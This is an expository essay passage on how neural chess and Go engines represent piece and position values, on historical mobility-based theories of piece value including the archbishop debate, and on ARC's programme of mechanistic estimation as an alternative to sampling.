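Cutting one part of the network can also make it seem less important than it is, because another part may do the same job. Sandmann and colleagues examined forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was clearly present and the solution was still the first choice just before the last layer. Cutting the connection in head 12 of layer 12 displaced the solution in 29.9% of these puzzles. When they also cut the corresponding connection in a head one layer later, the figure rose to 44.4%.

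### From choosing moves to evaluating positions

All of these interventions were aimed mainly at the policy output. In an appendix, Jenner and colleagues repeated theirs on the value output, using the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the correct move, and found similar results. Interfering with head 12 in layer 12 lowered the log odds by 0.49 on average, which would turn a 50% chance of winning into 38%. Head 3 in layer 14 was also very important for the value, but the appendix does not explain what it does.

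Sandmann and colleagues compared Leela's evaluations before and after a move. In the forgotten puzzles, its average predicted chance of winning was 21.6%, but it rose to 75.6% once the correct move was on the board. They relate the two evaluations by a standard equation. If π(m) is the probability that the policy gives to move m, and V(m) is the value of the position after it, then the value of the current position should be

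V = Σ π(m)·V(m).

For the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the direct prediction of 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, which the policy still sometimes plays. So the low evaluation is roughly what we would expect for a player who usually misses the win.

The equation and the direct prediction agree much less closely in individual positions. In one example, the policy gives a winning queen sacrifice by White a probability of 28.66%, and the value output gives Black no chance after it. Every other move leads to almost certain defeat for White. The equation therefore gives White about a 29% chance of winning, but the direct prediction is 12.3%. The equation describes how the outputs should be related after training on the same games, but it does not show that the network calculates V by averaging over its moves.

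In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed the computation in more detail. They approximated each layer of a newer Leela network with a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any square. Many features have a simple description, such as "an enemy rook covers this square". They then changed one feature at a time to see which moves and later features this affected.

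In the main example, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. A black rook on f7 would defend the pawn, but Black's knight on g7 blocks it. The rook feature was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activity to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability Leela gave the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. They could also explain why Leela slightly preferred another move, because switching off the feature that detected White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the mating move's probability to 90.6%.

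Lin and colleagues also list two features that track the value output. One is active mainly when Leela strongly favours the player to move, and the other when it strongly favours the opponent. In about 90% of sampled cases where the first was active, the predicted value was above 0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1. This is a correlation, and they do not trace either feature back to the pieces on the board.

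In Go, researchers have studied value outputs more directly, but mostly without examining the computation inside the network. *Explaining AlphaGo* (2019) describes training simpler networks to copy a value network and measuring which stones mattered after each new move. Go players then suggested the reasons, for instance that Black was about to capture a certain white stone.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, studied KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. They chose ten stones in a position, recorded the value output for all 1,024 ways of keeping or removing them, and calculated how much each combination contributed beyond its parts. For two stones A and B, this is

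v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither),

where v is the log odds that White wins. If v is 2.0 with both stones, 0.5 with either one alone and 0.2 with neither, the combination contributes 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2.

After adjustments that favoured simple patterns, more than 90% of the combinations had only small effects. Professional players agreed with some of the results, such as a low value for a white stone that wasted a move, but were puzzled by others. For example, one group of three stones favoured White, while another group that shared two of those stones favoured Black.

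The method shows which stones jointly affect KataGo's evaluation, but not how the network combines them. Two networks that gave the same values on all 1,024 boards would get the same explanation, even if they calculated them differently.

| Study | Program | Output studied | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | Leela | Policy, with value in an appendix | Activity on squares, attention weights |
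| Cruz | Leela | Policy | Activity on squares, attention weights |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Leela | Mainly policy, with a comparison of values | Attention weights, overall direction of activity |
| Lin and colleagues | Leela | Policy, with two features that track value | Individual features |
| Zhou and colleagues | KataGo | Value | Stones on the board |

None of the studies in the table follows the computation all the way from a queen on the board to its effect on the value output. Studies of networks trained on Othello, a simpler board game, do not fill this gap. The best-known experiments found that a network trained on lists of moves keeps track of the board, which Leela doesn't need to do because it receives the board as input.

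NNUE networks should be easier to analyze because they have only a few layers. In the early version, subtracting the queen's columns from the first layer's sums has exactly the same effect as taking the queen off the board. But Pálsson and Björnsson studied Stockfish's networks using probes and retraining, and did not trace how the queen's columns contribute to the final score.

### A computed score and a stored constant

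Suppose a network scores positions in pawns and, in effect, uses the formula

score = 9.5 × (White's queens − Black's queens − L),

where L is 1 if White is about to lose a queen for nothing and 0 otherwise. Each side has one queen, but White's is trapped, so the score is 9.5 × (1 − 1 − 1) = −9.5.

A researcher could patch in the value of L from a similar position where the queen can escape. The score would return to 0, showing that L is responsible for the whole disadvantage. The researcher could then trace L back and find heads that follow the moves of Black's pieces and detect that those pieces cover every escape square. This coverage is a real reason for the low score, and anyone can check it on the board. Lin and colleagues' example of the blocked rook is the same kind of reason, though it concerns a move rather than an evaluation.

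The circuit explains why the network counts the queen as lost, but not why losing a queen lowers the score by 9.5 pawns. That number is a stored weight, and nothing earlier in the network produces it. If training had set the weight to 7, every step of the analysis would be the same and the score would be −7. Looking ahead removes the need for such a constant only if it reaches the end of the game, as with a forced checkmate, because the rules fix the value of a win.

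In many chess engines, search does the first part of this work. It finds the capture of the trapped queen and can display the moves, so nobody needs to patch a network to learn that reason. According to the notes for *renegade-net-36*, the NNUE network of the Renegade engine, the network works best in positions without a winning capture. It mainly supplies what the search cannot, such as the worth of the queen.

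Some of that worth can be stored in a simple table. *PSQT (Piece-Square Tables)* (2026) describes a traditional evaluation that gives each piece a base value, such as 900 for a queen, plus a bonus or penalty for its square. Stockfish's training code gives its networks a similar table that is learned, with eight versions for different numbers of pieces. The table's entries go straight to the output, and the rest of the network adds its own adjustment. A researcher can read a queen's entry from the table, but there is no further computation behind that entry to trace.

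Defenders of the computational view can reply that finding the constant is still useful, because we then know when the network applies it. A second network might store no value for the queen and instead add 0.35 of a pawn for each square the queen can move to. On an open board, a queen in the centre has 27 moves and gets 27 × 0.35 = 9.45, almost the same as the stored 9.5. The two networks could agree closely in most positions where the queen is active. But if friendly pieces leave the queen only two moves, the first network still values it at 9.5, while the second values it at 0.7. Someone who had found the relevant weights could predict this difference before such a position occurred.

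The reply is right about what the network will do. It also rules out some explanations. A player who says that the first network values the queen for its mobility would be wrong about that network, even if that explanation fits the game well. But the second network also has a stored constant, and studying the circuit would not explain why each square is worth 0.35. Changing 0.35 to 0.25 would show how much the score depends on the constant, but not which of the two numbers better reflects what a queen's move is worth in chess.

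## Attempts to derive piece values from how the pieces move

For at least two centuries, chess writers have tried to work out what the pieces are worth from how they move, without counting the results of games. A network that gave a queen 0.35 of a pawn for each square it could move to would be following the same idea.

### Counting moves on an empty board

A rook has 14 moves from any square of an empty board. A bishop has 7 moves from each of the 28 squares on the edge, 9 from the 20 squares in the next ring, 11 from the next 12 and 13 from the four in the centre, so its average is

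(28·7 + 20·9 + 12·11 + 4·13)/64 = 560/64 = 8.75.

The same calculation gives a knight an average of 336/64 = 5.25 moves and a queen 22.75, the sum of the bishop's 8.75 and the rook's 14. According to Pav, people knew these averages in the nineteenth century. Koetke (1977), in *Creative Chess*, gets the same ratios from the probability that a piece attacks the enemy king when both stand on random squares. The probability is 3/36 for a knight, 5/36 for a bishop, 8/36 for a rook and 13/36 for a queen, so if a knight is worth 3, a bishop should be worth 5, a rook 8 and a queen 13.

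Counting moves puts the pieces in the right order but gets most of the ratios wrong. A rook has 2.67 times as many moves as a knight, but it was worth about 1.85 knights in AlphaZero's games. A queen has 4.33 times as many moves as a knight but was worth 3.1 knights. The ratio of queen to rook is much closer, at 1.63 by move count and 1.69 in AlphaZero's games. The errors are mainly in comparisons between the knight, which jumps, and pieces that slide along lines.

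Averaging over every square is also doubtful, because players don't put their pieces on random squares. In the forum thread *Help! Why don't fairy chess pieces have values?*, H. G. Muller, a physicist who also writes chess programs, imagines a rule that bans knights from the corners. The remaining 60 squares have 320 knight moves in total, so the average per square rises from 5.25 to 5.33, even though the rule only removes options.

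The direction of a move matters too. Muller (2008), in *Piece Values*, compares two invented pieces that can both step diagonally forward. One can also step straight forward, and the other can also step straight back. They have the same number of moves, but only the second can retreat. Muller expected it to be worth much more, though he had not tested this.

### Corrections to the count

Some early scales look like adjusted move counts. In a letter that Winter reproduces in *The Value of the Chess Pieces*, the chess historian Robert John McCrary describes one that Peter Pratt gave by 1805, with a pawn at 2, a knight at 9.25, a bishop at 9.75, a rook at 15 and a queen at 23.75. The bishop, rook and queen values are each exactly one more than the averages above, but the knight's is four more, as if Pratt had raised it to a level that players would accept. An 1817 edition, apparently by Pratt,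 has 40 pages of mathematical analysis and concludes that a knight is worth 3.05 pawns, a bishop 3.5, a rook 5.48 and a queen 9.94. These values are close to AlphaZero's, but an author who knows roughly what players think and can choose among many factors can easily reach a plausible answer.

Other writers had less success. Biddle assumed that a piece's value V is its attacking value A times its defensive value, and that its defensive value is its average scope S divided by V. This gives V² = A·S. His values for the knight, bishop, rook and queen were 2.89, 3.53, 5.84 and 10, but the pawn came out at 0.5, which made a queen worth 20 pawns. In 1905 the world champion Emanuel Lasker described earlier methods of calculation and then printed his own scale, which he said came from experience and not from those methods.

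The mathematician Henry Taylor proposed a different correction in 1876. He counted only safe checks, in which a piece attacks the enemy king from a square where the king can't capture it. This excludes adjacent squares, so the sliding pieces lose some of their moves but the knight loses none. A rook's average falls from 14 to 10.5, a bishop's from 8.75 to 5.69 and a queen's from 22.75 to 16.19.

In the mid-1970s Ralph Betza, who designs chess variants, adjusted the count for the other pieces on the board. If each square is empty with probability p, a rook can reach a square d steps away only if the d − 1 squares in between are empty, which has probability p^(d−1). A rook has on average (8 − d)/2 squares at distance d, so its expected mobility is

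3.5 + 3p + 2.5p² + 2p³ + 1.5p⁴ + p⁵ + 0.5p⁶.

With p = 1, the rook's average mobility is again 14. On a half-full board (p = 0.5), it is 6.0 and the bishop's is 4.75. *A Better Way to Calculate Mobility* explains that these figures are too low because the board empties as the game goes on. With p = 0.68275, or about 20 pieces left, the rook's mobility is 7.88 and the bishop's is 5.81. The table compares the three methods, scaled so that a knight is worth 3.

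| Method | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Piece that moves like a king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty board | 5.00 | 8.00 | 13.00 | 3.75 |
| Safe checks | 3.25 | 6.00 | 9.25 | 0 |
| Crowded board | 3.32 | 4.50 | 7.82 | 3.75 |
| AlphaZero's games | 3.28 | 5.54 | 9.34 | not measured |

Counting safe checks comes closest for the ordinary pieces, but it fails for a piece that moves like a king and can be captured like any other. The method gives a value of zero because the piece can only move to adjacent squares. An analysis of engine games on Lichess put its middlegame value at 3.12 pawns, compared with 3.08 for a knight. Muller argues that a plain count of moves overrates bishops mainly because other pieces block their lines, and that excluding adjacent squares only happens to move their value in the right direction.

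Betza's correction accounts for blocked lines directly, but Betza chose the value of p, 0.68275, to make the rook match a scale by the chess master Rudolf Spielmann, and jokingly called it the "Magic Number". Matching AlphaZero's rook instead would require a p of about 0.81, which would raise the bishop to 3.86, well above the 3.28 in AlphaZero's games. Betza also warned in *Ideal Values and Practical Values (part 4)* that the calculation finds a piece's mobility, not its value.

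None of these counts allows for forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. A piece with N possible targets has N(N − 1)/2 pairs of them, so its forking power should grow faster than N. Muller found growth of this kind in pieces that jump a short distance. In hundredths of a pawn, their measured values roughly followed

value = (30 + 5N/8)·N.

This gives 280 for 8 moves, 640 for 16 and 1,080 for 24. The measured values were 265 to 300 for pieces with 8 moves, 625 for one piece with 16 moves and 650 for two others, and 1,075 for one with 24. Muller's own explanation was manoeuvring rather than forking, since each new move also helps a piece get to where its other moves are useful. The formula fits either idea, and Muller wrote it after measuring the pieces.

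### The archbishop

The archbishop, a piece in Capablanca chess, moves as either a bishop or a knight. On an ordinary board it averages 14 moves, 8.75 as a bishop and 5.25 as a knight, which equals the rook's average. In *The Arithmetic of Chess Piece Strength on the n × n Board*, Feys (2026) proves that 8 × 8 is the only square board larger than 3 × 3 where the two averages are equal, but doesn't claim that the pieces are equally useful in a game. On the Capablanca board, which is ten squares wide and eight deep, the archbishop averages 15.3 moves and the rook 16.

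Muller (2015) describes measuring the archbishop's value by having programs play against themselves. One side starts with an archbishop and the other with something of similar value, such as a queen, or a rook, a knight and a pawn. After several hundred games, the side that did better gives up a pawn and they play the match again. Suppose the queen scores 62% against the archbishop, but 46% after its side gives up a pawn. The pawn shifted the result by 16 percentage points, so the queen's original lead of 12 points above 50% is worth 12/16 = 0.75 of a pawn.

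Muller based the values he published in 2008 on about 20,000 games. Each game began with at least 34 pieces on the board and no immediate threats, so that the results would not depend on a piece about to be lost. He used 432 starting arrangements to avoid favouring a piece that happened to begin on a good square. Two programs, one about 400 rating points stronger than the other, generally gave the same values, and so did games played ten times more slowly. The method also reproduced Kaufman's half-pawn bonus for the bishop pair.

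Muller (2016) values the queen at 9.5 pawns, the chancellor at 9 and the archbishop at 8.75. GNU's *Capablanca Random Chess (CRC)* lists the same values for these three pieces, with a rook at 5, a bishop at 3.5 and a knight at 3. On the ordinary board, Muller (2023) puts the archbishop at 8.25 when the queen is 9. The empty-board count gives the archbishop a similar value, 8 when a knight is worth 3, but only because it exaggerates the value of every long-range piece, giving the rook 8 and the queen 13.

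A program's piece values can influence the results of such matches. Reinhard Scharnagl, who had calculated values from mobility, claimed that eight knights beat four archbishops. When Muller played 100 games with his program Joker80, the archbishops won 80–20. Muller suggested that Scharnagl's program undervalued the archbishop and so traded it for too little. Muller's own two programs agreed with each other, which makes a similar error less likely in his results, but they could share a weakness.

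No fixed value for a piece is right in every combination of pieces. Muller notes that seven knights easily beat three queens when the pawns are equal, although by the usual values the queens total 27 points and the knights 21.

### Deduction and statistics

The archbishop's value surprised other people on The Chess Variant Pages, a website about chess variants. On 26 April 2008, Derek Nalls, who had written a long theoretical paper on piece values, listed six objections, one of which was that an archbishop could not be worth more than a rook and a bishop together. Nalls (2008) added that the "reputable models" of five people, including himself and Scharnagl, did not have this problem. Four days later, after running his own matches, Nalls accepted that the archbishop was extraordinarily valuable and reported finding a theoretical basis for its value.

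| Piece, in pawns | Nalls, 20 April | Muller | Nalls, 30 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Bishop | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Rook | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Archbishop | 7.1 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| Chancellor | 9.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| Queen | 10.2 | 11.2 | 10.3 |

Muller's figures are higher here than on his usual scale because the unit is a pawn at the start of the game, which he valued at less than a full point. Nalls's revision changed the archbishop's value by 2.3 pawns and no other piece's value by more than 0.2.

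Hans Aberg, who had designed a version of Capablanca chess, had a more general objection. Aberg (2008) contrasted a "deductive theory", which tries to find the best play by reasoning, with a "statistical theory", and argued that an opponent who knew the averages could aim for the special cases that the averages miss. Aberg thought the traditional values came from players classifying types of endgame by experience, not from statistics, and that strong players then learned the exceptions. Aberg later suggested starting with values for neutral positions, adding a bonus for the bishop pair, and then distinguishing good bishops from bad ones.

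Muller replied that chess as people play it is a game of chance. Players who cannot tell two positions apart choose between them more or less at random, so a large enough sample can measure their winning chances to any accuracy. He also appealed to the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many small random effects tends to follow a bell curve whatever the details of each effect. That doesn't answer Aberg, because the theorem does not fix the curve's average, which is what a piece value depends on. Muller's better argument was that his computer games and Kaufman's master games gave the same winning chances, though that comparison could cover only ordinary pieces.

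Aberg compared Muller's values to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Players who all rely on simple strategies might produce stable averages that would change if they learned to play differently. This is a fair objection to treating the averages as permanent facts about chess. But Aberg's alternative was also based on experience, sorted into types of position, rather than derived from the rules, and it had not produced the archbishop's value.

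### Explaining the archbishop afterwards

A bishop can reach only half the squares, but an archbishop can change colour with a knight move. Aberg suggested that this might be why the archbishop was worth nearly as much as a chancellor.

Joyce (2008) quotes a calculation by Jianying Ji based on this idea. On Ji's scale, a bishop would be worth 4.5 pawns, the same as a rook, but it loses a third of that because it can reach only one colour. Adding a knight removes the penalty, so an archbishop and a chancellor are both worth 4.5 + 3 = 7.5. This explains why the two pieces are close in value, but it puts both well below what Muller found. Joyce also doubted that removing the penalty could make up for the difference in mobility, since on an ordinary board a chancellor has 16 to 22 moves and an archbishop has 9 to 21.

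Muller's later experiments test Ji's calculation more strictly. He gave bishops an extra backward move that could not capture but let them change square colour. A pair of these bishops was worth only about a third of a pawn more than an ordinary pair. The modified bishops get no pair bonus, so if the ordinary bonus is half a pawn, each is worth (0.5 + 0.33)/2, or about 0.4 of a pawn, more than an ordinary bishop. For Ji's calculation to be right, the gain would have to be 1.5 pawns.

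Muller tested another pair of pieces, a rook that could also step one square diagonally and a bishop that could also step one square sideways, forwards or backwards. This bishop can reach both colours, so by Ji's reasoning the two pieces should be roughly equal. He measured the rook at 7 pawns and the bishop at 5.25, about the usual gap between a rook and a bishop. Access to both colours may contribute to the archbishop's value, but it cannot account for most of it.

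Muller's idea that moves help one another also conflicts with some results. In his formula for jumping pieces, combining pieces with N and M moves adds a bonus proportional to N·M. If the same rule held for sliding pieces, a knight's moves should help a rook more than a bishop, because a rook has more moves. But on the XBoard scale above, the archbishop is worth 2.25 pawns more than a bishop and a knight, while the chancellor is worth only one pawn more than a rook and a knight. At Aberg's suggestion, Muller also tested a piece that combines a queen and a knight. It scored 51.3% in 116 games against a separate queen and knight, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.1 ± 0.35 pawns. Muller suggested that a queen is already too powerful to gain much from the extra moves, which is reasonable but is another explanation added after the result.

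Betza came closest to making an earlier prediction. In *Ideal Values and Practical Values (part 1)*, he reports that several short-range pieces of very different strength became practically equal once each was combined with a knight. If the same were true of long-range pieces, an archbishop should be about as good as a chancellor. But Betza's finding was itself a pattern that had not been derived, and it doesn't give the value of either piece. Muller later wrote a more elaborate formula that takes account of most of the effects he had identified, but it still values the archbishop too low.

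Muller's main complaint about such theories was that they "POSTdict" values instead of predicting them. Ordinary chess has only a handful of piece values, so a formula with several adjustable numbers can match all of them and still be wrong about a new piece. In August 1993, Barney Pell wrote in an online discussion that his program METAGAMER derived piece values directly from the rules of a game. The mathematician Noam Elkies asked what value it gave a piece that combines the moves of a bishop and a knight. This was a good test because Muller didn't publish a value that a theory could be adjusted to match until fifteen years later.

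## The view that every fact fixed by the rules can be derived

Muller complained that theories of piece value only explained numbers that somebody had already measured. In 2026 Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, set a goal that would answer this complaint if met. He wrote that ARC was no longer prepared to treat the queen's value as a fact with no explanation. As an illustration, he supposed that a chess model is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen. He wanted researchers to be able to deduce that figure more accurately than they could estimate it by playing out many games. Nobody has yet deduced a figure of this kind for chess.

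In one sense such a deduction exists, because the rules, the two programs and the starting position fix the probability of every possible game. Anyone with unlimited time could list all the games and add up the probabilities of the wins. ARC claims that there is also a deduction that needs much less computation. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, describes this as a bold conjecture that, for every problem, estimates deduced from how a system works improve faster as computation grows than the best estimates from experiment.

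Christiano applies this view only to systems that are entirely computational. A game between two chess programs depends only on their code and the rules, whereas a language model also depends on text from the outside world.

### The no-coincidence principle

The idea comes from mathematics. ARC discusses a paper by Timothy Gowers on why mathematicians sometimes believe unproved statements. Often they have a rough argument that the statement should be true, and it would be a strange accident if it were false. ARC's no-coincidence principle goes further and holds that every surprising mathematical pattern has a reason, which in a suitable language is not much longer than the description of the pattern.

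ARC gives an example about prime numbers. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The number 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so it scores −1. The problem is to find the average score of all the numbers up to 2^30, which is about a billion.

Nothing obvious favours even or odd, so a sensible first estimate is 0. If the scores behaved like independent coin tosses, the average would typically be within about 0.00003 of 0. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, implies that sums of this kind do not grow much faster than sums of coin tosses. An average of 0.01 would be more than 300 standard deviations from 0. According to the principle, mathematicians who found such an average could also find out why.

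Christiano's evidence is the record of mathematics and physics. A researcher might expect a search algorithm to work 1% of the time and find that it works 99% of the time, or expect billiard balls to spread evenly over a table and find that they favour one side. Christiano writes that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough for their calculations to agree with it. The record is encouraging, but it consists of patterns that people noticed and cared about, which may be easier to explain than a typical pattern in a trained network.

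An extra queen is a surprise of the same kind. Someone who knew only that White and Black have the same rules would expect them to win equally often. The side with the extra queen wins far more often than the other, so there should be a reason much shorter than a list of the games.

### Deduction and sampling

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from how a system works. ARC has no formal definition of the word, but its working rule is never to assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones.

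ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how strict mechanistic estimation is. Suppose a program takes n yes-or-no inputs, and a rough argument suggests that its output averages 0. A researcher tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Anyone using sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2^n, because the researcher has checked only 100 of the 2^n cases and has no reason to think they are typical. With n = 20, that is about 0.0001. If the program always outputs 1, the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong until somebody explains why.

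The same caution helps with the prime factors. Suppose two researchers do the same calculations on 1,000 numbers chosen at random, which the rule allows, and find 520 with an even count of prime factors and 480 with an odd one. The first uses sampling and estimates the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04, assuming that the other billion numbers have the same average as the sample. The second makes a mechanistic estimate of 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004, assuming that the other numbers average zero, and gets much closer to the truth.

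By this standard, almost all the evidence about piece values comes from sampling. Pav's regression, Kaufman's fair trades and Muller's matches all depend on unexamined games resembling the examined ones. The standard also applies to the parts of a network. If two neurons rise and fall together in 100 positions, a researcher may not conclude that they do so in general without deducing it from the weights. Probes don't meet this standard, and neither do averages over thousands of puzzles, such as those in the patching experiments on Leela.

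### The matching sampling principle

Sampling is hard to improve on because the number of games it needs for a given accuracy does not depend on how complicated the system is. Let M be the result of one game, 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The average result of N games has an expected squared error of Var(M)/N. If N = 1/ε², the expected squared error is ε²·Var(M).

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that deduction can always do at least as well. For every program there should be an explanation, no longer than roughly the program's own list of parameters, and an estimator that uses it. The estimator must

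- take no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the program 1/ε² times;
- have a squared error of at most ε²·Var(M);
- be mechanistic.

The token game meets these conditions easily. The first player's chance of winning from (2,1) is 3/4, so the variance of one game is 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.1875. After 100 games the expected squared error is 0.001875, and the standard error, its square root, is 0.043. The recursion gets exactly 3/4 in two steps. It keeps this advantage in longer games. From (100,99), a single game can take up to 198 tosses, and the recursion must evaluate 9,900 positions, which is about as much work as 50 games. Fifty games would leave a standard error of 0.07, while the recursion is still exact.

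The recursion takes little computation because the order of earlier tosses makes no difference, so thousands of different histories lead to the same position. Chess has far too many positions for merging histories in this way to make the recursion practical. An explanation would have to identify further differences that an estimator can ignore, and the interactions it must take into account.

A small example from ARC shows what an explanation might contain. A program outputs 1 if coins 1 and 2 both land heads and coins 2 and 3 both land heads. Each condition has a probability of 1/4, so multiplying them gives a 1/16 chance that the program outputs 1. The correct probability is 1/8, because coin 2 appears in both conditions. The explanation only needs to include the fact that the conditions share a coin, and the estimator can calculate the rest.

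Some facts have no such structure. Suppose ten coin tosses decide a game, with no pattern in which of the 1,024 possible sequences win. To estimate the chance of winning, an estimator with time to check only 512 sequences should count each of the others as half a win. Its typical error is then about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples. This modest improvement is why ARC conjectures only that deduction can match sampling in every case. ARC expects deduction to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have much more structure to exploit.

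### Why the explanation cannot just contain the answer

The principle as stated so far allows an explanation that simply gives the answer. For the position (2,1), the explanation could be the number 0.75, which the estimator could copy out. It would be short, fast to use and perfectly accurate, but nobody would learn anything about the game from it.

ARC closes the loophole by asking many questions at once. The program now has two inputs, a context c and the random choices x. In chess, c could be the starting position and x the random choices that the players make during the game. One explanation has to serve for every c, and the requirement on the error becomes

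average over c of (estimate − true chance)² ≤ ε² · average over c of Var(M).

If each player can start the token game with 1 to 100 tokens, there are 10,000 starting positions. The recursion works for all of them, but the number 0.75 is useful for very few. In chess, a list of answers would be far longer than any network, so a short explanation has to contain something that applies to many positions.

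The estimator has to do well only on average, so it may do badly in a few positions. ARC chose an average because some contexts could be as hard to analyse as any computation, and an explanation fixed in advance cannot help with every one of them. The king move that begins the 262-move win could therefore remain unexplained without violating the principle, as long as such positions are rare among the starting positions.

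Because a short explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, ARC has a second version of the principle, in which an explaining algorithm builds the explanation while the network is being trained and takes about as long as the training. This version allows some statements that the estimator cannot check. Suppose developers train 1,000 chess networks and keep the one that did best in a short match. Part of that network's success was luck, and the explanation is allowed to record this because it is a fact about how the developers chose the network. But if the network won more often than its structure would suggest by accident, the explanation is not allowed to simply record that it did.

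### A route for chess

Christiano's proposal for chess starts with games in which both sides choose random legal moves, with no neural network or good player involved. The task is to estimate White's chance of winning from a given position more accurately than by playing out random games. Christiano thinks this problem is probably very tractable, and expects the solution to be no more complicated than the rules of chess. The solution would track how various features of the position change during the game, then add interactions between two features, then three, and so on, for more precision.

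An example with invented numbers shows why the interactions matter. Suppose each side's queen has a 60% chance of surviving the next 20 moves. If the queens' survival were independent, White would have the only queen with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. But queens are often captured in exchanges, so they tend to disappear together. If both survive with probability 0.45, instead of the 0.36 implied by independence, White has the only queen with probability 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15. The extra 0.09 is the covariance of the two queens' survival. A mechanistic estimator would have to deduce it from the way queens move and capture, rather than estimate it from a sample of games.

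NNUE's output should correlate with the result of the game even when both sides play at random, and the second step is to deduce how strongly. A good explanation might also let researchers calculate how adjusting a weight would change the correlation. Christiano considers this very ambitious and puts it at perhaps halfway to explaining a large language model.

The deduction about random play would show how much a queen improves the chance of winning, and the analysis of NNUE would show how the network's stored numbers reflect that advantage. Together they would explain why those numbers suit the game, which the study of circuits does not.

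Estimating a queen's value from random games still would not explain why it is worth nine pawns. Random players leave their queens where the opponent can take them and overlook most of the captures and checkmates that a queen makes possible, so a queen's value in their games could be quite different. To derive the 9.5 pawns in AlphaZero's games, the estimator would have to account for how AlphaZero chooses moves. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the full goal as predicting how often one chess program beats another from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. That requires an explanation of both programs. A learning process would have to find the explanation if the program is a neural network. If the program is hand-written, people would write the explanation themselves, and Christiano conjectures that this would not be much harder than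 writing the program.

To pass the test that earlier theories of piece value failed, such an estimator would have to calculate an archbishop's value from the rules for the piece and a program that plays with it, without any matches or anyone adjusting a formula afterwards.

### Networks with random weights

ARC's strongest results so far concern untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plainest kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds up the products and replaces negative results with zero. The weights are random and stay fixed. The paper estimates the network's average output when its inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

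If a number z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus gives the average of max(z, 0) as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 samples would have a standard error of 0.058. The calculation is harder in a network because the numbers in a layer depend on one another, and after the first layer they no longer follow a bell curve exactly.

Wu and colleagues deal with this by tracking cumulants, which are summary statistics of a set of random numbers. The first-order cumulants are the averages. The second-order ones are variances and covariances, like the 0.09 for the two queens. Those of higher order measure how far the numbers depart from a bell curve. The algorithm

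1. starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly;
2. calculates how the first table of weights changes them;
3. approximates how replacing negative numbers with zero changes them again;
4. repeats the last two steps for each layer and reports the average of the output.

Including higher orders takes more computation but reduces the error if the network is wide enough. The algorithm never runs an input through the network.

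The researchers proved that for a network of fixed depth with n numbers in each layer, the best version of their deductive method reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so deduction is faster by a factor of about n for very wide networks. The proof covers only high precision and layers that use a smoother rule than replacing negatives with zero, but the experiments did replace negatives with zero.

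In networks with 256 numbers per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as accurate as sampling, measured by squared error for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as accurate. With eight, they were less accurate than sampling at the highest order the researchers tried. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, most of which goes to minor operations in the current code. The researchers expect to fix this with more programming.

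Deduction has its greatest advantage with rare outcomes. Suppose an event happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing the event at all would take around 10^18 samples, but someone who knows this structure can measure each condition separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm used about as much arithmetic as taking 5,695 samples, and it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. A researcher who took 5,695 samples would usually see no cases of such rare events and estimate zero.

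ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to problems in which many simple factors are multiplied. One such problem is estimating how many ways a long list of random conditions can be satisfied, where each condition has the form "A or B or not C". A single condition fails in one of the eight combinations of its three variables, so ten conditions that shared no variables would all hold with probability (7/8)^10, or about 0.26. Conditions that share variables are not independent, so the estimate has to change. ARC's method multiplies in one condition at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the information most likely to affect the final average. It roughly matches or beats sampling on this problem and on one about the overlap of random regions in space. It is further behind sampling on a third problem, estimating the permanent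 of a random table of zeros and ones (a sum of products similar to a determinant).

| System | Has it learned anything? | Deduction compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Wide random network, 2 hidden layers | No | About 1,000 times as accurate |
| Wide random network, 4 hidden layers | No | 10 to 100 times as accurate |
| Wide random network, 8 hidden layers | No | Behind at the highest order tried |
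| Random lists of conditions, overlapping regions | No | Roughly equal or better |
| Random permanents of zeros and ones | No | Behind |
| Trained network with 32 parameters | Yes | Roughly equal |
| Trained network with 432 parameters | Yes | No adequate estimate |

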